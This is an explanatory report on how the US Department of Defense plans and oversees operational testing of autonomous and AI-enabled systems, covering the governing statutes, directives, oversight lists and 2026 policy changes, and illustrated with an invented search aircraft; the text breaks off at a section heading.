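# Operational testing of autonomous systems in the US Department of Defense, and what it asks of machine teammates

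## What operational testing is and who carries it out

In operational testing, ordinary troops try out a military system under conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange, before the US Department of Defense buys it in quantity. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) The testers work for neither the manufacturer nor the office that manages the purchase. They assess whether a unit can carry out its mission with the equipment. Equipment that meets its specification can still fail this test. For example, a radio can pass every bench test but be too hard for a tired soldier to use in the rain.

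Operational testing developed around machines that people operate, such as rifles, vehicles and radars. The department now applies it to systems that act on their own, some of which share a task with people much as a colleague would. Under department policy, testers of these systems need to record whether the mission succeeded and also gather evidence of how the machine came to act and whether the people working with it could tell when it was going wrong.

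### Developmental, operational and live fire testing

A new system goes through developmental testing first. Engineers from the contractor and from the programme (the government organisation that manages the purchase) check the design against its specifications and look for faults while a redesign is still affordable. Specialists often run the equipment, and breakages are acceptable because the tests are meant to find faults. According to Defense AT&L (2014), the department's acquisition magazine, a realignment in June 1999 moved most of the Pentagon's central test resources to the operational side and nearly abolished the developmental office, which a reform act revived ten years later.

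Congress defined operational testing in section 139 of *Title 10*, the part of the U.S. Code that governs the armed forces. It is a field test, "under realistic combat conditions", of a weapon, a munition or other equipment, or of a key component. The test is meant to determine whether the item is effective and suitable for combat use by "typical military users". The definition also covers evaluating the results.

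Many of the detailed rules follow from those few words. Because the users must be typical, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which sets out the general procedure for operational and live fire testing, lets contractors' employees take part only as far as they would operate, maintain or support the system on real missions. Because the test must happen in the field, tests based only on computer models, simulations or document analysis do not count as operational testing, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a summary of the statute, though simulation may add to what a live trial finds.

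The instruction divides operational testing into five types of event:

- An early operational assessment can be largely a paper exercise. Testers study design documents, simulations and early test data, and warn the programme manager of risks.
- For an operational assessment, trained units may use a prototype or pre-production version in conditions as realistic as the testers can manage.
- Initial operational test and evaluation is the main event. Trained operators use production-representative articles, which means hardware from the intended parts, tools and processes, with the intended software, in a dedicated field test.
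- Follow-on testing comes later, when the system, its mission or the threat has changed, or when someone needs to confirm that an old deficiency has gone.
- An operational demonstration serves programmes on the department's fast route for prototyping and rapid fielding.

Live fire testing examines what happens when weapons hit. Under section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, testers fire at a vehicle or platform with the kinds of munitions an enemy would use, paying particular attention to casualties among its users. They also fire major American munitions and missiles at realistic targets. The law requires the first kind of test, which assesses survivability, for major systems with features that protect their users and for any others the Secretary of Defense designates, so an uncrewed aircraft is not automatically covered. The department's own instruction extends live fire testing to cyber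 and electromagnetic attack, and to any system critical to operations that can degrade, disable, deceive or destroy forces or missions.

### Why Congress created an independent office

Until the 1980s the services largely judged their own weapons, and a service that had spent years arguing for a weapon had an incentive to judge it favorably. Congress responded in 1983 by creating the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, known as DOT&E and called here the operational test office. In an August 2026 letter quoted in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cited a 91–5 Senate vote and two failures that led to it, the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun's poor test results. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group Project On Government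 Oversight (POGO), gives the same two causes.

The M16 jammed in firefights. A House subcommittee concluded in 1967 that the main cause was a change in the ammunition's propellant that the Army had made without test data to justify it. The Sergeant York, a radar-guided gun on a tank chassis, did so badly in trials that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in 1985, two years after the office was created.

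Warren, Norcross and POGO were arguing against cuts to the office, so they had a motive to present its origins as a rescue story. Older documents support the main points of their account. *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a Heritage Foundation paper by Asman from the time of the debate, cites Senator William Roth's June 1983 statement on the need for an independent test office. A 1995 letter in the Congressional Record, from opponents of a proposal to repeal section 139, describes strong bipartisan support at the founding and credits the office with promoting a "fly-before-you-buy" approach.

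Congress protected the Director's independence by law. The President appoints the Director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and must explain any removal to both Houses. The Director may give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without clearing them with anyone. Under the U.S. Code, the Director and staff are independent of every official responsible for acquisition, and the Director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it. Someone who had helped develop a design would find it awkward to condemn it later. These protections do not guarantee resources. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff by more than half in May 2025, as POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* reports.

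Live fire testing became a legal requirement in 1986, after a dispute over the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier. Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* recounts how Colonel James Burton ordered a test with Soviet weapons against a Bradley full of fuel and ammunition. The night before, soldiers replaced the ammunition with cans of water. The statute now requires the tested vehicle to be "configured for combat", with all the flammables and explosives it would normally carry.

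### The four qualities that testers judge

Testers reach findings on up to four qualities, which the Department of Defense defines in its instruction. *Operational effectiveness* is the degree to which a unit with the system can carry out its missions in a realistic and hostile environment. The definition applies to the whole unit, including its people, so an excellent sensor that overwhelms its crew with alerts can leave the unit ineffective.

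*Operational suitability* concerns whether a force can field the system and keep it working in use. It covers reliability, maintenance, transport and supply, as well as the interface, training, manuals and number of people the system needs.

*Survivability* is the degree to which the system and any users can withstand an attack and resume the mission. Testers look at how easily an enemy can find and engage the system, what a hit does to it, and how quickly it recovers. Testers assess *lethality* only for offensive weapons. It is the degree to which a weapon can destroy, disrupt or degrade the target's functions.

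The split matters for autonomous systems because they can do well on one quality and badly on another. Software that finds targets faster than any crew may still be unsuitable if nobody in the unit can work out why it has stopped.

### From developer to tester to decision-maker

Each service has an operational test agency, which plans and runs its trials and reports directly to the service's chief. These are the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center and the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. The operational test office sits above them and reviews the plans and results of the programmes on its oversight list, which includes the largest programmes and others the Director selects.

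The programme manager starts by chartering a working group of testers, users, intelligence staff and engineers. The group writes the test strategy, the approved document that sets out all of the programme's testing. Contractors and developmental testers then run their trials. Staff from the operational test agency observe, and keep data that meets pre-agreed criteria for their own evaluation. Before the operational test, a readiness review covers the earlier results, unresolved technical risks, safety certifications and entry criteria. If the programme is on the oversight list, the operational test office must approve the plan before the operational test can start.

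Afterwards, the agency and the office each analyse the data independently. The agency reports to its service chief, to the programme manager and, for listed programmes, to the office. The office then sends its own report to the Secretary, to the congressional defence committees and to the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether the programme moves to its next phase.

Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, makes this sequence a legal requirement. A major programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the first small batches, until initial operational testing is complete. A neighbouring section lists supplying production-representative articles for operational tests among the purposes of those batches. The department's instruction adds that the office's report must also have reached the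 Secretary and Congress. The decision-maker therefore has the chance to see the results first, but may still buy a system that performed poorly.

### Why autonomy strains the model

This kind of testing works well enough for a rifle or a truck, because engineers can inspect the design, repeated trials give much the same results, the fielded item matches the one tested, and a trained person can step in before a fault causes harm. Each of these conditions holds less firmly for a system that acts on its own.

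In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, and a tester who wonders what happens when two radar contacts overlap can read the relevant lines. A machine-learning system instead draws its logic from patterns in training data. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's AI test manual, warns that such models often depend heavily on operating conditions in ways that are difficult to anticipate. Testers therefore lose the ability to infer performance in one condition from results in another. If a truck starts at minus 20 degrees and at plus 40, an engineer can usually be confident that it will start at temperatures in between. An image classifier that finds boats at dawn and at noon might still miss them in mid-morning glare, and examining its design would not reveal the problem.

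Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, write that small changes in input, sometimes too small to detect, can alter the output, and that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Both work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that serves the department. Comprehensive testing was arguably already out of reach for any complicated weapon, but they sensibly recommend that evaluators go beyond the conditions they tested and describe the system's capabilities, limits and risks.

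Results also vary between runs. Statisticians have long planned trials to account for chance, since shells scatter and missiles miss, but machine learning adds another source of variation. According to the manual, testers should allow for the possibility that several training runs on the same inputs will produce different models. A developer who retrains a model on unchanged data may therefore deliver one that behaves differently from the version tested.

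Software also changes after testing, as the M16's propellant did, but nobody can see or handle the change. Developers issue updates, the conditions of use drift away from the data a model learned from, and some systems keep learning in the field. Under both the instruction and the manual, the department continues testing throughout a system's working life, with more frequent follow-on tests for systems that change quickly. That is probably the right response, but it turns what was mainly a gate before production into permanent work that needs funding.

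The loss of the operator is easier to overlook. People who use ordinary equipment compensate for many of its errors. A sonar operator who knows that the set shows false echoes near a reef ignores them, and the trial succeeds partly because of the operator. Without that person, the system may act on a false echo. A person who remains as supervisor or partner may see only the machine's conclusion and have seconds to judge it. The Department of Defense therefore has testers assess whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

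### What counts as autonomous, and which document decides

The AI test manual defines autonomous systems as those with "the authority to make decisions independently without human intervention". They are typically uncrewed and may contain sensors, AI models, robotics and analytic software. The definition depends on authority rather than technology, so a machine that follows hand-written rules can be autonomous if it is allowed to act on its own, while a learned model that only advises a person is AI-enabled but not autonomous.

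The manual's glossary doesn't define "machine teammate" or "human-machine teaming", even though the department requires every test strategy under the manual to include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming, and requires test agencies to evaluate the teaming's effectiveness and suitability. Jordan and Sparrow describe machines becoming "less like tools and more like team-mates" but don't specify where the change occurs. The manual's requirements for testers suggest a working definition: a machine teammate is an autonomous system that shares a task with people, who must anticipate, interpret and sometimes correct its actions.

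The importance of such a gap depends partly on the manual's rank in a hierarchy of rules, where each level must comply with those above it.

| Level | Main example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Title 10, sections 139, 4171 and 4172 | Who oversees testing, and what must happen before full production |
| Directive | DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems | Policy and responsibilities across the department |
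| Instruction | DoD Instruction 5000.98 | General procedure for operational and live fire testing |
| Manual | DoD Manual 5000.101, the AI test manual | Further procedure for AI-enabled and autonomous systems |
| Guidebook | The 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems | Advice on method |

DOT&E's *Legislation* page lists seven sections of Title 10 in all, and most of the others concern which programmes count as major and who decides on them. According to DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*, the department issued the instruction and the manual on 9 December 2024, in a set of one instruction and five manuals. The instruction replaced the operational and live fire parts of the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020), an earlier set of rules for all testing. The instruction gives the AI test manual's number as 5000.97, but the department published it as 5000.101.

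According to Jordan and Sparrow, instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, and guidebooks explain how to meet those requirements. The guidebook in the table, which DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates to 27 February 2025, gives practitioners methods for the earlier, developmental stage.

Who can grant an exception or waiver also depends on rank. The Director can approve exceptions to the AI test manual for systems on the oversight list. Only the Secretary of Defense or the President can waive the live fire statute. The Secretary must certify to Congress that the testing would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and the President can waive it only in time of war or mobilisation.

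### An example: the search aircraft

An invented example is an uncrewed search aircraft that works with a crewed one. It flies ahead, scans an area with its sensors and decides for itself where to look next, using software trained on earlier sensor images. When it classifies something as a contact of interest, it sends a report to the pilot of the crewed aircraft, who accepts or rejects it. The pilot has other work and often cannot see what the search aircraft has detected.

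## Working out which rules apply to a system

Before anyone can plan a trial of the search aircraft, the programme manager needs to know which rules apply to it. That depends on whether the aircraft is a weapon, how the department is buying it and what kind of software it runs. A system can be fully subject to the AI test manual but not to the weapons autonomy directive, or the other way round, and some important kinds of software may be subject to neither.

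### Deciding whether it is a weapon

The Department of Defense's weapons autonomy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the November 2012 edition. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from design to use, whether or not the force they apply is lethal. It does not cover unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, and systems that are not weapon systems.

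Within the directive, a system's category depends mainly on who selects the target.

| Category | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | The system, once active, with no further operator input | Required unless an exemption applies |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | The system, but an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | Required unless an exemption applies |
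| Semi-autonomous weapon system | An operator, who chooses individual targets or a specific group of them | Not required |
| Unarmed platform | Nobody | Not required, because the directive does not apply |

A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets by itself. It may also point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer the munition over the last stretch. Some homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous, provided their users follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker detects only the chosen targets when it switches on.

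### Testing under the directive

Section 3 of the directive sets testing requirements for every weapon system within its scope, including semi-autonomous ones. They apply regardless of a programme's acquisition pathway or whether it is on the oversight list. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news site NOTUS, describes the directive as lacking specific testing protocols for AI, although it does contain some brief requirements.

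Programmes must carry out verification, which checks that a system matches its design, and validation, which checks that it does the job its users need. They must also run realistic developmental and operational tests. The work includes:

- repeated cyber testing, to check that the weapon can survive in a contested network
- tests of whether any AI is robust enough to meet its design requirements
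- analysis of emergent behaviour that nobody anticipated
- confirmation that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data

The reprogramming requirement is unusual because it covers the repair process as well as the weapon. If an armed version of the search aircraft kept mistaking a decoy for a boat, testers could give the developer images of the decoy and time how long the developer took to deliver a corrected version. Fielding that version quickly carries a risk because it is also the least tested.

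The directive continues to apply after initial operational testing. Programmes collect data on the system and test further changes, as the operational test office directs, to make sure that critical safety features still work. The rules refer to *operating states*, which describe the system's status at a given moment, and to a *state transition matrix*, which shows how it can move between states. The search aircraft might have states for transit, searching, reporting and returning to base. A new state needs its own tailored tests, and a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. This works best for software with clearly defined modes, since a retrained image classifier could behave quite differently without adding a recognisable new state.

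The Department of Defense's definition of failure includes human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, jamming and decoys, as well as broken parts and bad code. A bad outcome that a tester traces to the operator therefore still counts as a failure. Programmes must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, but the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

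Some of its design rules are central to working with a machine. The interface must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant personnel must also be able to audit and explain the technologies and data sources. A tester could not determine whether a weapon meets any of these rules by counting hits and misses.

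### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon system needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

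Before development, the reviewers mostly examine designs and plans. They check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force, and that the programme plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action. The standard of testing must match the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause.

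Before fielding, reviewers need evidence that the system meets the human judgement requirement with the actual interfaces, training and tactics, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour found in tests or use. They also check that someone will monitor changes in the environment, the input data and the way units use the system. A final legal review replaces the preliminary one from the earlier stage.

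The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or saturation attacks, and that select only materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people
- operator-supervised weapons that select materiel targets to defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
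- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets

Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements. The under secretary for acquisition must make sure that department guidance requires programmes to document why a weapon is exempt.

An earlier approval can cover a new variant, but the variant needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the reviewers approved. When software changes every few months, someone has to decide each time whether the change is substantial, and the directive provides no way to measure that.

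The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy organisation, criticised the 2023 edition for keeping waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous. Outsiders have little chance of finding out how often waivers or ambiguous terms affect whether a weapon is reviewed. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The 2023 edition also created a working group, with a member from the operational test office, which advises programmes on whether a weapon needs review and on problems that reviewers might raise.

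### Acquisition pathways

The department buys equipment by several routes, which it calls acquisition pathways. Large hardware programmes usually pass through a series of formal milestones. Other pathways serve urgent needs, rapid prototyping and fielding, and software released in frequent instalments.

DoD Instruction 5000.98 sets out operational testing for the different pathways, and the choice of pathway mainly affects which test comes before which decision. A major programme has initial operational testing before full production, while a programme on the rapid route may have an operational demonstration. The AI test manual refers programmes to the events in the instruction and a companion manual, and adds no separate rules for each pathway. Each programme sets the scope of those events in its test strategy.

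A faster acquisition pathway changes the timetable and the type of test event, but testing is still required. The weapons autonomy directive makes the services responsible for suitable developmental and operational testing "regardless of acquisition pathway".

The pathway also affects when the senior reviews take place. In a major programme, formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision that commits the department to developing the product. In other programmes it starts after the preliminary design review that ends the work of maturing the technology. Fielding is defined as making a weapon available for operational use, including in prototyping efforts, so a programme can't avoid the second review by calling the weapon a prototype. An armed prototype counts as fielded if a unit takes it on a real patrol, but not if it only flies in an exercise.

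### What the AI test manual covers

The Department of Defense's AI test manual is broad in some respects. Paragraph 1.1 covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems on any acquisition pathway, along with secret special access programmes and purchases outside the usual framework, such as missile defence. The manual can apply to systems that aren't weapons, such as an unarmed aircraft or a maintenance tool that predicts engine faults, as well as to a missile seeker.

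The manual is limited to machine learning, neural networks and other adaptive algorithms that enable autonomous decisions. It concentrates on supervised learning, which the department considers the most mature area for these test procedures. In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples paired with the right answer, such as thousands of sensor images labeled "fishing boat", "patrol boat" or "empty sea".

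The manual expressly excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI "and other advanced types of AI". In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, from a score that rewards good results. Generative AI produces new material such as text, images or computer code. The department committed to updating the manual when test procedures for these types mature. The wording described here dates from December 2024, so anyone relying on the exclusion should check the department's issuances website for an amended version.

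The exclusion makes some technical sense, because testers can calculate the manual's basic measures only if they know the correct answers. These measures are accuracy, the share of a model's answers that are correct; precision, the share of its positive reports that are correct; and recall, the share of real positives that it finds. If the search aircraft reports 50 boats and 40 of them are real, its precision is 80%. If there were 100 boats in the area, its recall is 40%.

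An answer key is much harder to write for the excluded types. When software has learned on its own to manoeuvre an aircraft, each turn changes the inputs it receives next, and a turn that looks poor may prove useful a minute later. A language model asked for a plan of attack might produce several acceptable plans, or a different one each time. Testers can judge these systems only by assessing whole missions or using experts, and both take more time per result.

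The exclusion is less clear for mixed systems. Many autonomous systems contain several models, and the department requires test strategies to consider each model as well as their combined results. Suppose an aircraft uses a supervised classifier to find boats and a reinforcement-learning model to choose its route. It is unclear from paragraph 1.1 whether the second model excludes the whole aircraft from the manual. The more sensible reading is that the manual still covers the aircraft and lacks only the procedures for the excluded model, since otherwise a developer could avoid the manual by adding one small component. The manual also requires test plans to allow for "hallucinations", which it defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content. This suggests that its drafters expected some systems under test to include generative AI.

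### Systems left uncovered, and what testers can use instead

The gap now includes software that the department uses in war. Large language models such as Claude and ChatGPT can analyse data and help troops identify likely targets, and NOTUS describes such use in the war in Iran. The Pentagon has also announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Agents are programs that carry out a series of steps with limited supervision. Those built on language models would fall under the exclusion for generative AI. If the department also classes them as planning aids rather than parts of a weapon system, the weapons autonomy directive does not apply to them either.

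Flight software that learned its tactics in a simulator is better covered by the rules if it controls an armed aircraft. The AI test manual leaves out reinforcement learning, but Section 3 of the directive makes no distinction between types of AI. A tester would still have to analyse emergent behaviour, check robustness and confirm that engineers can reprogram the software, though without the manual's detailed procedures.

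DoD Instruction 5000.98 still applies to an unarmed system with an excluded type of AI. Its basic requirements for typical users, realistic conditions, and findings on effectiveness and suitability do not depend on how the software learned. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer is also responsible for issuing guidance on testing AI, and the 2025 guidebook offers methods for the developmental stage.

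A programme can also follow parts of the manual voluntarily. The parts about people apply well to language models, because users need to anticipate and correct a language model just as they do an image classifier. Withholding test scenarios from the developer is useful for any kind of machine learning. Precision and recall suit language models less well, so the programme needs to agree other measures with its testers before the trial and write them into the test strategy. Voluntary measures are easy to drop, however, when money or time runs short.

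### What changed in 2026

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, which ended on 3 September, to update the weapons autonomy directive and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum also called for a roadmap that includes an AI test range for national security uses.

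No reissued directive was publicly known by December 2026, but one could exist, since the department revised its targeting doctrine that April without a public announcement. The January 2023 edition remains the one to use for planning, though a programme that is years from fielding will probably be judged against a later edition.

Hegseth had already pressed for faster adoption in a January memorandum about becoming an "AI-first" force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes an order of 9 January that would require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order also implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints. Neither Liang nor NOTUS mentions any change to testing requirements, so a programme cannot use their accounts to justify dropping a test.

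The counter-drone memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September is more specific. It applies to systems that detect and stop hostile drones, and Executive Gov, a trade news site, reports its main terms. If another service or agency has cleared a component, a configuration or a test result, approvers must use the existing documents to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. A service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests suggest that the risk is low or that troops can manage it, officials will grant an interim approval, which may carry conditions or an end date, so that units can use the system while the longer-term paperwork continues.

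Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. The corrections described in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) concern which lawyers handle the legal reviews and do not affect testing.

Reusing results is reasonable for a radio mast or a power supply but riskier for a learned model, because two bases can face the same drone in very different surroundings. A classifier that tells drones from birds over a desert may do worse on a coast full of gulls. Under the memorandum, a material change that creates new risk reopens the safety review, but someone has to recognise that a new location can be such a change. Interim approval carries a similar danger if officials infer low risk from a trial at a single site. An expiry date and a requirement to send back field data would reduce that danger.

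Many of these weapons will not need senior review. For example, an operator-supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base fits the directive's exemption for local defence. Without that review, test results carry more weight in the decision to field the gun.

### The dispute over definitions

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary, pointed this out about the earlier edition. It is also true of the 2023 edition, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention. Yet a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The official may have been describing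 current practice rather than a requirement.

According to NDTV, the April targeting doctrine describes a different practice, in which AI systems would initiate actions while people monitored them. A weapon that worked this way would probably count as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and would need senior review unless it qualified for an exemption.

The directive's categories also overlap. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select and engage targets by itself, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone fits both definitions if it has software to choose targets but its operators are under orders not to use it. The directive's flow chart classifies such a drone by its intended use, so it does not need senior review. Testers would be wise to try the unused capability anyway, or at least to check that nobody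 can switch it on by accident.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) focuses on the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive includes a particular formation of enemy tanks among its examples and excludes general classes, such as every tank of one model. Tan imagines a brigade sending a drone swarm against a formation that reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, and whether the operator's original selection still covers whatever they find.

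Testers could stage this case on a range by having the target vehicles disperse after the operator has approved them. They would learn how often the swarm attacks a vehicle outside the original group, which would give the lawyers and policy officials firmer evidence for their debate.

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is harder to test. Tan notes that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level varies with the situation. The argument has some merit, since a ship's crew under missile attack can't deliberate like a planning staff. But testers can't pass or fail a system against a standard that changes with the circumstances, so the programme has to translate it into things they can observe, such as how long the operator has to decide, what the screen shows and whether a command to stop arrives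 in time.

### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have tried to put some of this into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence authorisation bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would make the directive's review process a legal requirement and specify criteria for testing. According to Liang, it would also require records of target selection data and logic, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses. The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

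Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), on 8 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. It is still a proposal, so no programme has to comply with it. The bill would apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or engage targets, or to suggest courses of action in decisions about force.

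Several of the bill's provisions would affect testing. Each system would have to keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operator actions that are detailed enough for a review after an engagement. It would also have to tell operators, in or near real time, about the quality and sufficiency of the data it relies on. The directive now requires feedback on the system's status, and a green status light could meet that requirement. Under the bill, the search aircraft's display might also have to show that haze had degraded its images.

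The bill would also widen senior review to cover all AI-based weapons within its scope, including semi-autonomous ones, unless they are exempted. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by itself, while the directive's definition uses "select and engage". Read literally, the bill would make a weapon that only identifies targets autonomous, yet it also lists identifying targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. Its drafters would need to resolve this before programme staff could reliably tell which category their weapon belongs to.

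### Applying the rules to the search aircraft

The search aircraft in its original form carries no weapon, so it falls outside the weapons autonomy directive and needs no senior review. The AI test manual applies because the aircraft directs its own search and its developers trained the classifier on labelled sensor images. DoD Instruction 5000.98 also applies, and the acquisition pathway determines which operational test comes first.

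If the developers had used reinforcement learning for route planning, the manual would provide no procedures for that part. Testers could still place boats in the search area and record how many the aircraft flew past, how much of the area it covered, and how long the pilot waited for a report.

It is less clear whether the directive applies if the crewed aircraft is armed and its pilot attacks the reported contacts. The directive excludes the search aircraft because it is unarmed, but it lists cuing targets to an operator among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon system, and the two aircraft together do that. Tan expects more cases like this as autonomy spreads across networks of connected platforms. The pair would not need senior review, since the pilot selects the targets, but Section 3's testing requirements would apply if the department treated them as one weapon system. The programme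 manager should ask the working group whether it does before designing the trial.

Now suppose that the search aircraft itself carries a missile and fires only at contacts the pilot has selected. That makes it a semi-autonomous weapon, which is exempt from senior review but subject to the directive's testing and design rules. Accepting a report, which on the unarmed aircraft meant that the contact was worth attention, could now also mean permission to destroy it. If one button is used for both, testers should expect some pilots to press it with the wrong meaning in mind, and under the directive's definition that faulty interaction is a system failure.

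A further change would let the aircraft choose and attack targets by itself when it loses its radio link. That would make it an autonomous weapon, which needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles requires a supervising operator who can intervene. A pilot with no link cannot intervene, so the exemption would be difficult to claim even if the aircraft fired only at incoming missiles. The HALO Act would go further than the directive and prohibit the design, because it would allow an uncrewed weapon that lost communications to attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

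## Finding out who will check the test

The service that buys the search aircraft will test it through its own operational test agency. The programme manager needs to know whether anyone outside the service will check that agency's work. That depends on the oversight list, which the operational test office shortened by about a third in 2025, after Hegseth ordered it to cut most of its civilian posts. In 2026 the department began setting up organisations for autonomous systems, and these organisations may take over some of the testing.

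### What a place on the oversight list changes

A programme can be on the oversight list for one kind of testing and not for another. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's 2024 web page *Test and Evaluation Oversight List*, the operational test office publishes the list jointly with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. They designate programmes separately for developmental, operational and live fire oversight. For the search aircraft, the operational designation matters most.

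| Task | Listed for operational testing | Not listed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and running the trial | The service's operational test agency | The service's operational test agency |
| Approving the plan | The operational test office has the final say | Officials within the service |
| Judging whether the testing was adequate | The agency and the office, separately | The agency |
| Reporting the result | The agency reports within its service, and the office reports to the Secretary and Congress | The agency reports within its service |

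Testing is adequate when it is large and realistic enough to support its conclusions. Suppose a test agency flies the search aircraft six times in clear weather and truthfully reports that it found every boat. A reviewer from the operational test office can object that the flights didn't show how it performs in haze. Because the office has to approve the test strategy, the reviewer can raise this before the trial, when another six flights are still possible. As POGO explains, the office later confirms that the service carried out the tests it promised.

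A programme that is not on the list still has to test. The AI test manual applies to it and, if it is a weapon, so do the testing rules in the weapons autonomy directive. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025), a trade news article, notes that the services' own agencies will keep running trials and that acquisition executives can request the office's involvement in particular cases. But the programme loses the outside reviewer who can insist on more flights, and the separate report to Congress.

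According to POGO, past Directors generally agreed when Congress asked them to add a programme to the list, and Congress supplied the money. At a hearing in July 2025, Amy Henninger, the nominee for Director, declined to promise that she would agree to such requests. This matters for small autonomous aircraft, which may cost too little to be on the list unless someone asks.

The Army's new rifle, the XM7, shows what a partial listing can leave out. In the summer of 2025 the office dropped operational oversight of the rifle and kept only live fire oversight. Live fire trials would not show how the rifle holds up in the field, or whether a squad carrying 140 rounds per soldier for it fights better than one carrying 210 for the old rifle, the comparison POGO wanted. The office had reported that the XM7, with its electronic sight, had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without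 a critical failure. The Army can keep working on that problem, but it no longer needs the office to agree that its operational tests are good enough.

Finding out whether a programme is on the list has become harder for outsiders. In July 2026, DOT&E's *Publications* page still linked to a public version dated 14 May. By August, its *T&E Oversight List* page offered only a version dated 2 July, which requires a military access card. The department also removed the links to its annual test reports, citing operational security, and POGO has since archived the reports and oversight lists it could find. A programme manager with an access card can check the list on DOT&E's site. Anyone else has to rely on an archived list, which may be out of date because the office issues new ones irregularly.

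### The cuts of May 2025

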